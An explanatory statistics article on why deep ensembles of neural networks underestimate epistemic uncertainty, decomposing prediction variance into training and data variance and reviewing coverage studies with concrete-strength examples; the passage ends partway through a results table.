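# Why deep ensembles underestimate uncertainty from finite training data, and how large the gap is

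## How a deep ensemble produces an uncertainty estimate

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks that have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random seeds. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training tunes the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, so each training run produces a slightly different function. The ensemble averages the networks' predictions and uses how much they differ to measure how uncertain the average is.

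Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as an easier alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which try to infer a full probability distribution over the weights. Researchers had combined networks for decades to improve accuracy, but the new aim was to produce a usable estimate of uncertainty. The method is easiest to follow in regression, where the network predicts a number.

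### Noise, epistemic uncertainty and two kinds of interval

Suppose that each observation y equals a true function of the input plus noise:

y = f(x) + ε, where ε follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²(x).

Let x be a recipe for concrete and y the pressure, in megapascals, at which a test cylinder of that recipe breaks. Suppose that for one recipe the mean breaking pressure f(x) is 40 and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. The noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation between cylinders of the same recipe, and it would remain even if f(x) were known exactly. An engineer estimating f(x) from a limited number of cylinders also faces epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the true function that more data or better training could reduce.

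The split between the two depends on the model's inputs. If the recipe leaves out the curing temperature, the effect of temperature counts as noise, but once the engineer records it, the model can learn that effect. For this reason, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split a modelling convention in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

A confidence interval should contain the true value f(x), while a prediction interval should contain a new noisy observation, here the strength of the next cylinder. Suppose the engineer's estimate is 42, with a standard error of 3. The 95% confidence interval is 42 ± 1.96 × 3, or about 36 to 48. For the prediction interval, the variance of the estimate (9) and the variance of the noise (16) add to 25, so the standard deviation is 5 and the interval runs from about 32 to 52. If the engineer then breaks many more cylinders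 and the estimate becomes 41 with a standard error of 1, the confidence interval shrinks to a third of its width, about 39 to 43. The prediction interval narrows much less, to about 33 to 49, and more data cannot bring it below about ± 7.8 because the noise in individual cylinders remains.

### What each member outputs

An ordinary regression network has one output, and training minimises its squared error. That leaves nothing from which to read the noise. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave each network two outputs for every input, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and minimised the following loss, summed over the training examples:

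½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

Up to a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood of y under a normal distribution with that mean and variance. Raising the variance increases the logarithm but shrinks the second term. If the mean misses by 4, the loss is 2.69 at a predicted variance of 4, where the second term is large, and 2.20 at a variance of 64, where the logarithm is large. The lowest loss, 1.89, comes at a variance of 16, the square of the miss. Over many similar inputs, the best variance is the average squared miss, so the network can learn the size of the noise without any labels for it.

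A single network of this kind gives a prediction interval but does not indicate how wrong its own mean might be. The method uses several networks to estimate this. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five and trained them independently, so the runs can go in parallel. They also tried training on slightly perturbed inputs as an optional step, and found no significant gain on their regression benchmarks.

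The members differ only in their initial weights and the order in which they go through the training examples. They share the architecture, the loss and the whole dataset. In the concrete example, all five networks train on the same cylinders, including those that are strong or weak by chance.

The term "deep ensemble" is not always used this strictly. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 studies that used ensembles to estimate uncertainty in medical image segmentation. In seven of them, the method was described as a deep ensemble but reused the networks from cross-validation, which trains each network on a different part of the data (80% of it in the usual five-fold version). Disagreement between these networks mixes the effect of the seed with the effect of the held-out data, so it is a different quantity from the one discussed here.

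### Combining five members

To predict, the ensemble gives each member equal weight and forms a mixture of their normal distributions. The mixture's mean is the average of the members' means, μ̄(x). Its variance splits into two parts:

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²

Here M is the number of members and the sums run over them. The first part is the average noise variance. The second is the variance of the members' means at that input, the spread, and a deep ensemble offers it as its epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five members give these outputs for the concrete recipe:

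| Member | Mean μₘ | Noise variance σₘ² | Squared distance from the average mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 14 | 4 |
| 2 | 42 | 18 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 43 | 17 | 4 |
| 5 | 41 | 16 | 0 |
| Average | 41 | 16 | 2 |

The prediction is 41 and the total variance is 16 + 2 = 18. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single normal distribution of the same mean and variance, which makes intervals easy to compute. The 95% prediction interval is then 41 ± 1.96 × √18, or about 32.7 to 49.3.

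The original recipe stops there. To get a confidence interval out of it, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, dropped the noise terms and kept only the spread:

μ̄(x) ± t × √spread

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. For five members and a 95% interval, it is 2.78 rather than 1.96 because a variance estimated from five numbers is itself uncertain. In the example, the interval is 41 ± 2.78 × √2, or about 37.1 to 44.9, which happens to contain the true value of 40.

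The confidence interval reliably contains the true value only if the members disagree by the right amount. If all five had output 45, the spread would be zero and the interval would be a single wrong point. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, makes this point about members that converge to highly correlated solutions. No derivation guarantees the size of the spread, and *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) describes it as practical but heuristic.

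A common shortcut is to train the members on squared error, without a variance output, and treat the spread of their predictions as the whole predictive uncertainty. The resulting intervals are far too narrow for new observations. On a dataset of song release years, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the 80% prediction interval from five such networks contained only 20% of the test observations. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a similar result for forest biomass, where intervals of one standard deviation either side of the prediction contained 41.8% of observations instead of the expected 68%, approximately. These failures come mostly from leaving out the noise, so they do not show that the spread is too small as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

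### Coverage and the bootstrap

A 95% interval is meant to contain its target in 95% of repetitions of a procedure. Each repetition draws a new dataset, trains a new ensemble on it, and builds the interval at the chosen input. Coverage is the fraction of repetitions in which the interval actually contains its target. For the concrete recipe, the target of a confidence interval is 40 every time, while the target of a prediction interval is a new cylinder each time. A 95% interval with coverage above 95% is called conservative. If its coverage is 70%, the interval is too narrow or in the wrong place.

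Nobody knows f(x) for real concrete, so a test of confidence intervals needs simulated data. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) describes a procedure that keeps the inputs, generates targets from a known function with known noise, builds intervals at several levels such as 95, 90, 80 and 70%, and counts how often the intervals at each input contain f(x) over many simulations. Sluijterman and colleagues used 100 simulated datasets. That is enough to detect large errors in coverage but not small ones, since the intervals of a method whose true coverage is 95% can easily contain f(x) in 92 or 98 of 100 simulations.

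Coverage needs to be counted separately for each input because an average over inputs can hide errors. The more common check holds back part of one real dataset and reports the share of held-back observations that fall inside their prediction intervals. If a method's 90% intervals covered 100% of the time for half the inputs and 80% for the other half, it would score exactly 90% on that check despite having the wrong coverage at every input.

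A second weakness of the usual check is that badly understated epistemic uncertainty hardly affects prediction intervals when the noise is large. If a method gives the engineer's estimate a standard error of 0.5 instead of the true 1, the standard deviation behind the 95% prediction interval falls from 4.12 to 4.03, and the interval still contains about 94% of new cylinders. The 95% confidence interval, however, is half as wide as it should be, and its coverage drops from 95% to about 67%.

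The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate how much a fitted model would vary between datasets. It refits the model to altered versions of the one available dataset, made either by drawing the original examples at random with replacement or by simulating new targets with the fitted model (the parametric bootstrap). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues considered resampling the examples but trained every ensemble member on the full dataset, because resampling made their results worse.

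### How ensembles became the baseline, and where they stand

The 2016 paper compared five-member ensembles on ten regression datasets with Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of a single network at prediction time and estimates uncertainty from how much the predictions vary. The paper scored both methods by the log-likelihood of the test observations, which penalises predictive distributions for having the wrong centre or the wrong width. The ensembles had the better average score on eight of the ten datasets, though several of the gaps were within the error bars. Their point predictions were less accurate on eight of the ten, probably because they were trained for likelihood rather than squared error, according to Lakshminarayanan and colleagues.

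That was a mixed win on small problems, but the recipe was easy to try because it only required running the existing training script five times. In one of the larger comparisons that followed, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested many methods on classification tasks where the inputs drift away from the training data. Later work relies heavily on that benchmark to claim that ensembles beat the approximate Bayesian methods. The usual explanation, which Gillis and Trappenberg relay, is that networks with different seeds settle into separate low-loss regions of weight space, while most Bayesian approximations explore the area around a single solution.

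In their July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" for uncertainty in deep learning. They add that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated, and that compute grows in proportion to the number of members, which makes ensembles impractical where even one training run needs a lot of it. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) found that five-member ensembles had the best likelihood score of all the methods they tried on two standard regression datasets. The margin over a single network with a variance output was clear on concrete strength (0.093 against 0.134, lower being better) and tiny on Boston house prices (−0.139 against −0.134).

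Some papers question how useful deep ensembles are for estimating uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) showed on image classification that one larger network can match the ensemble's gains in uncertainty estimation. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) found that, in networks for linked data such as molecules and road maps, an ensemble typically raised the likelihood of the test data by about 5% in regression and by less than 1% in classification, against roughly 20% in older image-recognition results, because the members agreed too closely. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves, for two idealised training regimes, that disagreement between members reflects the training procedure and not the epistemic uncertainty it is supposed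 to measure.

Most of the evidence for deep ensembles comes from ranking them against other methods by scores on noisy test labels. Such a ranking can be correct and still be weak evidence that a confidence interval for f(x) has the right width, as the engineer's halved standard error illustrates. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give a specific reason to expect the interval to be too narrow: the ensemble's spread leaves out the variation that would come from drawing a different dataset.

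## Why members trained on one dataset cannot show the data variance

A network's prediction for a single input, such as the engineer's concrete recipe, can be treated as a random quantity that depends on which cylinders are in the training set and which seed the engineer used. Changing either one while keeping the other fixed would change the prediction. A deep ensemble trains every member on the same cylinders and varies only the seed.

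### Splitting the variance of a prediction

Suppose that only four datasets could have arisen, that only two seeds exist, and that all eight combinations are equally likely. The true mean strength is 40 megapascals, as before, and the networks predict the following:

| Dataset | Seed a | Seed b | Mean over seeds | Variance over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 44 | 42 | 4 |
| 2 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 1 |
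| 3 | 41 | 43 | 42 | 1 |
| 4 | 36 | 40 | 38 | 4 |

The eight predictions average 40 and have a variance of 6.5. Part of that variance comes from the seed: within a single dataset the variance is 4, 1, 1 or 4, which averages 2.5. The rest comes from the dataset: the means over seeds are 42, 38, 42 and 38, and their variance is 4. The two parts add up to exactly 6.5, as the law of total variance requires:

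Var(prediction) = E_D[Var_s(prediction | D)] + Var_D(E_s[prediction | D])

D is the dataset and s is the seed. E is an average and Var is a variance, each taken over the variable in its subscript, and the bar means "with D held fixed". The first term of the sum is the training variance, T, which is 2.5 in the table. It measures how much predictions differ between seeds on one dataset, averaged over datasets. The second term is the data variance, V, which is 4. It measures how much the seed-averaged prediction differs between datasets.

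The law holds for any random quantity with a finite variance, whatever its distribution and however the networks are trained. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) used it to separate the effect of sampling the data from the effect of optimisation in neural networks. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) base their analysis on the same split in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, where they call the first effect data variability and the second procedural variability.

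### What the spread estimates

An ensemble trained on dataset 1 samples only from that dataset's row of the table. Once the dataset is fixed, the members are independent draws from a single distribution, so the textbook result for a sample variance applies. The deep-ensemble formula divides the sum of squared deviations by M, and its expected value is therefore (M − 1)/M times the variance over seeds. Averaging over datasets gives:

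expected spread = ((M − 1)/M) × T

V does not appear in this formula. As members are added, the spread tends to 4 on dataset 1 and to 1 on dataset 2, and neither value can be used to estimate the difference between 42 and 38. Extra members give a more precise estimate of the variance over seeds, but only for the dataset they were trained on. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the factor (M − 1)/M, but the result still estimates only T.

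*Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to ensembles that predict the energies of arrangements of atoms. It concludes that the expected spread is at most the full variance of the prediction, and that the spread does not reflect bias because all members have the same bias.

Testing this step directly requires many datasets, which in practice must be simulated. Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from a known function with known noise and trained 10 networks with different seeds on each. They used these 200 networks to compute both terms of the law at every input, then compared the terms with the spread of an ordinary ten-member ensemble. The spread matched the training variance but was smaller than the total variance. For real data, where new samples can't be drawn, they suggest splitting the dataset into separate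 parts and treating each part as its own dataset. This is only an approximation because each network trains on fewer examples.

The same problem arises in classification, where a common measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual ones. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across the classes. If every seed gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 with one dataset and 0.6 with another, the members of an ensemble trained on either dataset agree perfectly, so the measure is zero. Across the two datasets it is 0.063, because the averaged probability of 0.75 has an entropy of 0.562 and the individual entropies average 0.499.

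Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, split this measure into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to the seeds. The deep ensemble formula is the seed part, computed on the original data instead of a resampled version. They use the split to defend ensembles, since the seed part was usually larger in their classification experiments. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, explain that the variance and entropy versions look alike because both follow from a general law of total variance, which covers squared error, log-loss and other scores that reward honest probabilities.

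### What averaging removes

A deep ensemble predicts with the average of its members, so the error that matters to its user is the error of that average. With the dataset held fixed, the members are independent, and averaging M independent quantities divides their variance by M. Averaging does not change their expected value, so the seed-averaged prediction for each dataset stays where it was. Putting both facts into the law of total variance gives:

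Var(average of M members) = V + T/M

Huang and colleagues prove this formula as a proposition, and Sluijterman and colleagues derive it from a model of the errors. Averaging the members does not reduce the data variance, because they all learn from the same cylinders, some of which happened to be strong or weak, and their average keeps the resulting error.

With the values from the table, T = 2.5 and V = 4, the two formulas give:

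| Members | Variance of the average | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 4.50 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 4.25 | 2.25 |
| 50 | 4.05 | 2.45 |
| No limit | 4.00 | 2.50 |

The first few members bring most of the gain in accuracy. After that, the variance of the average levels off at V = 4 and the expected spread levels off at T = 2.5. V and T are different quantities and need not be equal.

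### Whether the two errors must be independent

Sluijterman and colleagues start from a stronger assumption than the law of total variance. They write the prediction of member i as the true value plus a data error plus a training error:

predictionᵢ = f(x) + e_data + e_train,i

All the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The data error has no index i because every member shares it. Huang and colleagues object to the independence assumption because the training error and the data error both depend on the same training set. The training error is the gap between a real ensemble and an ideal one with infinitely many members, and the data error is the gap between that ideal ensemble and its limit with infinite data. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, make a practical version of the objection: changing the size or make-up of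 the dataset can help or hinder the optimisation, so nobody can strictly separate the two effects.

This dependence appears in the table of eight predictions, where seed b predicts 4 more than seed a on datasets 1 and 4 but only 2 more on datasets 2 and 3. For such cases, *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) splits the variance symmetrically into a part due to the data alone, a part due to the initial weights alone, and a remainder that neither explains by itself. In the table, the data alone account for 4, the seed alone for 2.25 and the remainder for 0.25.

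The law of total variance has no separate term for the remainder. Holding the dataset fixed puts the remainder in T, which gives a split of 2.5 and 4. Holding the seed fixed would count it towards the data instead, giving 2.25 and 4.25. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) shows that the labels can mislead, because part of what other researchers had called initialisation variance in an earlier decomposition disappeared when one averaged over training sets. For deep ensembles, holding the dataset fixed is the sensible choice, because averaging over seeds shrinks the remainder along with the rest of T.

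The formula V + T/M still holds because it doesn't require independence. The objection is a bigger problem for the confidence interval. A user has only one dataset, and the spread estimates the variance over seeds for that dataset, not T, the average over datasets. A large ensemble would have a spread of 4 on dataset 1 and 1 on dataset 2, so the first interval would be twice as wide as the second. But the ensemble averages, 42 and 38, both miss the true value by 2.

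### New targets or a whole new dataset

"Another dataset" can mean two things. Sluijterman and colleagues keep the inputs fixed and let only the targets vary, which for the engineer means testing new cylinders of the same recipes. For this reason, they prefer the name "random targets" to "finite data". Huang and colleagues draw new pairs of input and target, so another dataset would also contain other recipes.

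By the law of total variance, the data variance over whole pairs is the variance due to the targets, averaged over possible sets of inputs, plus the variance due to the inputs. Varying only the targets therefore gives, on average, at most the full data variance. *What causes the test error?* (2020) splits the variance of a prediction further, into contributions from the sampled inputs, the label noise and the initial weights.

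For example, suppose that f rises by 1 for each unit of x, and that 25 inputs fall uniformly within 1 unit on either side of the point of interest. A simple model predicts the average of the 25 targets, each of which has noise of variance 1. The noise contributes 1/25 = 0.04 to the variance of the prediction. The positions of the inputs contribute (1/3)/25 = 0.013, because the average is higher when more of the inputs lie on the right. The data variance is therefore 0.053 if both inputs and targets vary between datasets, and 0.04 if only the targets do.

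With the inputs fixed, the 0.013 still contributes to the error, but as bias instead of variance. For example, if most of the 25 inputs lie on the right, every repetition with those inputs will predict too high a value. The simulation procedure described in the first section also keeps the inputs fixed, so such errors count as bias in the coverage it measures.

The distinction matters most when the labels have no noise. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* deals with such a case, since a given method of calculating the energy of an arrangement of atoms always returns the same number. Recomputing the targets for the same arrangements changes nothing, so the variance due to targets is zero. Training on a different selection of arrangements would still produce a different model. The members of a deep ensemble share both inputs and targets, so their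 spread omits the data variance under either definition.

### Two gaps, and the point where errors cancel

How far the spread falls short depends on what it is meant to estimate. If it is meant to estimate how wrong a single network might be, the target is V + T. The expected spread is (M − 1)/M × T, which is always below that target, even when V is zero. In the running example, a five-member ensemble has an expected spread of 2.0, while a single network has a variance of 6.5.

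The user of an ensemble, though, relies on the average, whose variance is V + T/M. The confidence interval from the first section leaves out V, which narrows it. It also uses the spread without dividing by M, which widens it by counting far more training variance than the average has.

Setting the expected spread against the variance of the average shows which one wins. The following arithmetic combines the formulas above and comes from neither Sluijterman and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues. The interval rests on too small a variance when:

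V + T/M > ((M − 1)/M) × T, that is, when V > ((M − 2)/M) × T

For five members, the break-even ratio V/T is 0.6. Below that ratio the interval is too wide on average, despite the missing term, and above it the interval is too narrow. The break-even ratio is 0 for two members, 0.33 for three, 0.8 for ten and close to 1 for very large ensembles. Dividing by M − 1 when computing the spread raises the five-member ratio from 0.6 to 0.8.

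The consequences for coverage follow from Student's t distribution if both errors are normal, the prediction has no bias, and the training variance is the same for every dataset. For a five-member ensemble and a 95% interval, they are:

| V divided by T | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% |
| 0.6 | 95% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 1.6 (the running example) | 86% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 4 | 71% |

Coverage falls rather slowly. An ensemble whose data variance equals its training variance omits half of a single network's variance and still covers the truth 91% of the time. This is why the size of V relative to T matters so much. Sluijterman and colleagues estimated the ratio on four simulated datasets at between about 0.6 and 1, at or somewhat above the break-even point. Adding members to the ensemble in the running example raises coverage only from 86% with five members to 88% with an unlimited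 number.

The cancellation depends on leaving the spread undivided. Dividing it by M would give the variance of the ensemble's average if the members' errors were independent. Here it gives T/M instead of V + T/M, so the interval is too narrow whenever V is above zero. In the running example, an interval built this way from the M − 1 version of the spread covers the truth 59% of the time with five members and about 18% with fifty. Coverage falls as the ensemble grows because the interval's width shrinks towards zero while the data error stays the same size.

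### A case with no spread at all

A one-parameter model is the simplest example of the missing term. Suppose an ensemble estimates a mean from 25 measurements with noise variance 1. Each member is a single number θ, which starts at a random value and is trained on squared error. The loss has one minimum, at the average of the 25 measurements, so every member converges to that average wherever it starts.

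The ensemble's spread is 0, so its confidence interval is a single point with zero coverage. The average of 25 measurements has a true standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2, so a correct 95% interval would extend about 0.39 on either side. All of the variance is data variance, and the ensemble's spread includes none of it.

Stopping the training early would leave some disagreement between members. If their starting values have a variance of 1 and each training step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the fitted value, their variance after 20 steps is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015. This variance depends on the step size and the stopping time but not on the noise in the data, so it could match the true variance of 0.04 only by coincidence.

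In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) prove that, in linear regression, any members that minimise the same strictly convex loss (one with a single lowest point) are identical once the data are fixed. They describe this lack of diversity as a failed sanity check for ensembles that rely only on random starting weights.

They also examine how to repair the linear case. Each member gets its own random anchor, a value towards which a penalty pulls its weights, and fresh random noise on its targets, so the members no longer train on identical data. When both are the right size, the members follow exactly the distribution that Bayesian inference would assign to the weights.

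In the example of the mean, suppose that θ has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct Bayesian variance after 25 measurements is 1/26, or 0.0385. Random anchors with the prior's variance produce a variance of only 1/26², or 0.0015. Adding noise of variance 1 to the targets, to imitate their randomness, contributes another 25/26², or 0.037, which is nearly all of the total of exactly 1/26.

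A modeller could skip the target noise here by multiplying the anchors' variance by 26. Dwaracherla and colleagues accept that anchors alone can be enough in special cases. They are not enough in general, because when the signal-to-noise ratio differs between directions in the input space, any unbiased ensemble that uses only anchors stays some distance from the correct distribution.

The loss of a neural network has many minima, so the ensemble members differ and the linear case overstates the problem. But the linear case does show that the design of a deep ensemble doesn't guarantee a spread as large as the data variance, because in that case the spread is zero and the data variance is not.

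### An exact formula for a very wide network

Extremely wide networks are closer to real networks than one-parameter models are, but they can still be solved on paper. Each weight moves so little during training that the output changes almost linearly with the weights. The network then behaves like kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted combination of the training labels. The kernel K(x, x′) measures how strongly an example at input x′ affects the prediction at x.

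Huang and colleagues derive the prediction of such a network after training. Let s(x) be the output of the untrained network, X the list of n training inputs, y the list of labels, I the identity matrix, and L the strength of a penalty that discourages the weights from moving away from their initial values. The trained network predicts:

prediction(x) = s(x) + w(x) · (y − s(X)), where w(x) = K(x, X) (K(X, X) + L n I)⁻¹

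In words, the network starts from its initial output and adds a smoothed version of the gaps between the labels and its initial outputs. Because its penalty pulls towards each network's own starting point, the method amounts to kernel regression with a random shift. Rearranging the terms separates the two sources of variance:

prediction(x) = [s(x) − w(x) · s(X)] + w(x) · y

All members share the weights w(x), which depend on the inputs, the kernel and L. Only the bracket differs between members, since it contains the random initial function s. The labels appear only in the last term, which is the same for every member. The variance between members is therefore the variance of the bracket, which does not depend on the labels.

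The members of a very wide ensemble would disagree exactly as much if the engineer replaced all the measured strengths with random numbers. The law of total variance alone does not imply this. If the measurement noise were ten times as large, the data variance would rise a hundredfold, but the spread among members would not change.

The formula also resolves the dispute about whether the training error and the data error are independent. If only the targets vary between datasets, the bracket depends only on the seed and the last term only on the data, so the two errors are independent, as Sluijterman and colleagues assume. If the inputs vary too, w(x) changes with the dataset and appears in both parts, so the errors are dependent, as Huang and colleagues say. Each group is right under its own definition of a new dataset, at least for networks that follow the formula.

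#### One input measured many times

Suppose that the engineer has measured a single recipe n times and wants a prediction for that same recipe. All n inputs are identical, so the kernel has one value k and the initial network has one output s. The matrix formula collapses to a weighted average of the initial output and the mean of the labels, ȳ:

prediction = s × L/(k + L) + ȳ × k/(k + L)

Take k = 1, L = 0.1, initial outputs with a variance of 1, unit noise and n = 25. The weight on s is 0.1/1.1 = 0.091 and the weight on ȳ is 0.909. The variances are:

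- **Between members:** 0.091² × 1 = 0.0083
- **Between datasets:** 0.909² × 1/25 = 0.033

The data variance is four times the training variance, far above the break-even ratio of 0.6. The average of five members has a variance of 0.033 + 0.0083/5 = 0.035, while the expected spread among them is 0.8 × 0.0083 = 0.0066. If the true value is 0, the mean of the initial outputs, the prediction has no bias, all errors are exactly normal, and the five-member 95% interval covers the truth 71% of the time. For any other true value, the penalty also biases the prediction towards 0.

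As L approaches zero, the initial output drops out of the formula, the spread goes to 0, and the data variance goes to 0.04, as in the earlier example of estimating a mean.

What happens with more data depends on how the penalty scales. The ratio of data variance to training variance in this model is the noise variance times k², divided by n × L² × Var(s). Two ways of choosing L lead to opposite trends:

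| Measurements | L | Training variance | Data variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.0083 | 0.033 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.0083 | 0.0021 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.0006 | 0.0095 | 16 |
| 400 | 0.00625 | 0.00004 | 0.0025 | 64 |

If L is constant, the training variance stays at 0.0083 while the data variance falls in proportion to 1/n, so an ensemble that is far too overconfident at 25 measurements is underconfident at 400. Huang and colleagues rely on a similar setting for their large-sample results, with L approaching a positive constant. If L instead falls in proportion to 1/n, as the weight penalty did in the experiments by Sluijterman and colleagues, the training variance falls faster than the data variance and the ensemble becomes relatively more overconfident as n grows. So theory alone does not support the common intuition that the missing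 term stops mattering once the dataset is large.

#### Inputs away from the training data

The gap also varies between inputs. Suppose the engineer asks about a second recipe that has no measurements, and let c be the kernel value between the two recipes. The prediction for the second recipe is the initial output for that recipe plus (ȳ − s) × c/(k + L).

If c is 0, the measurements have no influence and each member returns its initial output, so the training variance is 1 and the data variance is 0. If c is 0.5 and the initial outputs at the two recipes have a covariance of 0.5, the training variance is 0.75 and the data variance is 0.008. In both cases the members disagree widely, as a user would hope. At the measured recipe, however, the members nearly agree, and most of the variance comes from label noise, which they all share.

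This fits ensembles' reputation for flagging unfamiliar inputs. In this model, the same formula gives a spread that is large away from the data and too small near it. Neither spread gives much information about the true function at the unfamiliar recipe, where the average of many members is close to 0 whatever f(x) is.

#### How far the formula reaches

According to Huang and colleagues, the formula requires a network wide enough for the linear approximation to hold exactly, initial weights drawn independently from normal distributions with a particular scaling, and training that uses the whole dataset at every step and runs to the end. Under these conditions the order of the examples has no effect, so the initial weights are the only source of randomness. They say that the error at realistic widths is extremely difficult to quantify, and that one may read their work as a theory of linearised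 networks. Their correction for real ensembles is built on the formula, so it depends on the same assumptions.

The conclusion that disagreement among members does not depend on the labels is the one most likely to fail in practice. A network of ordinary width adapts its internal features to the labels, so the labels can influence how much the members disagree.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies a related model, in which each network's random internal features stay fixed and training adjusts only the last layer. Every network has more features than training examples and can fit the data perfectly. All members share the dataset and differ only in their random features. Each member's prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, with weights determined by its random features, so multiplying every label by ten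 multiplies the variance across members by a hundred.

The spread still does not estimate the data variance. Dern and colleagues prove that it equals the expected squared difference between one member and an infinitely wide network trained on the same data. It therefore measures how much enlarging the network would change the prediction. In their model, the spread vanishes as the width grows because the last layer effectively starts from zero and has no random initial output to preserve. Label noise and variation between datasets remain at infinite width.

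Dern and colleagues' result depends on not assuming that the random features are normally distributed. Earlier analyses made that assumption, which makes the spread proportional to the predictive variance of a Gaussian process, a model that many researchers regard as a gold standard for uncertainty. Dern and colleagues argue that the assumption does not fit common neural networks. With the widely used ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, and more training examples than input dimensions, a feature's values at the training inputs can determine its value everywhere else, whereas normally distributed features would keep some randomness at new inputs. Without the assumption, they find that the spread generally has neither a Bayesian interpretation nor the classical one in terms of repeated datasets.

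## What coverage experiments on regression tasks found

Whether a real ensemble's confidence interval is too narrow depends on the ratio of the data variance V to the training variance T, which their formulas do not determine. An experiment can show whether the interval is too narrow for a given task, but only if the experimenter knows the true function and can draw many datasets. Most published coverage figures come from one held-out test set of real observations, so they meet neither condition.

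### What a held-out test set leaves unchecked

The engineer can check only prediction intervals against held-out cylinders, because f(x) is unknown for real concrete. These intervals depend on estimates of both the noise and the epistemic uncertainty, and *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* points out that errors in the two can cancel. Suppose the noise has a variance of 16 and the engineer's estimate of f(x) has a variance of 9, for a total of 25. A method that reports 22 and 3 gets the total right, so its prediction intervals are correct, but its 95% confidence interval contains f(x) only 74% of the time. Jiménez and colleagues found both errors in a deep ensemble trained on simulated data with almost no noise, which reported too much noise and too little epistemic uncertainty.

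A test set of exact values of f(x) would still not be enough to measure coverage, because a model's errors at different inputs are related. Suppose that strength is proportional to a single input, f(x) = ax, and that the model estimates a. The confidence intervals for f(x) then either all contain the true values or all miss them, depending on whether the interval for a contains the true slope. A method with exactly 95% coverage would cover every test point on about 95 datasets out of 100 and none on the other five. Neural networks are more flexible, so their errors are less closely related, but averaging them out still takes repeated datasets.

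In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), a ten-member ensemble predicts how a car's bumper beam deforms. The targets come from a physics simulation without measurement noise, so the held-out values are the true values. A band of two standard deviations either side of the mean should cover about 95% of them, but it covered 42.2% on average. Coverage on the five held-out crashes ranged from 5% to 67%, and the coverage on the best three was partly due to one badly trained member that widened the band. On the worst crash, the members agreed closely and were all wrong in the same way. With a single training set, nobody can tell how much of that shared error came from the particular crashes in it (data variance) and how much would recur with any training set (bias).

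Averaging coverage over inputs also hides errors. *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Models* (Sluijterman, 2025) distinguishes conditional coverage, which must hold at every input, from marginal coverage, which must hold only on average. For example, a forecaster could reach 90% marginal coverage by predicting a single, wrong temperature on three days a month and an interval from −100 to 100 degrees on the other days.

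### The large held-out study

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, ran what they describe as the first large-scale study of coverage for popular uncertainty methods in deep learning. For regression, they split each of nine real datasets into training and test parts 20 times and counted how many held-out observations fell inside 95% prediction intervals. The table gives their results for an ensemble and, for comparison, ordinary linear regression, with interval widths in standard deviations of the target.

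| Dataset | Ensemble coverage | Ensemble width | Linear regression coverage | Linear regression width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 59% | 0.44 | 95% | 2.04 |
| Concrete strength | 59% | 0.48 | 94% | 2.46 |
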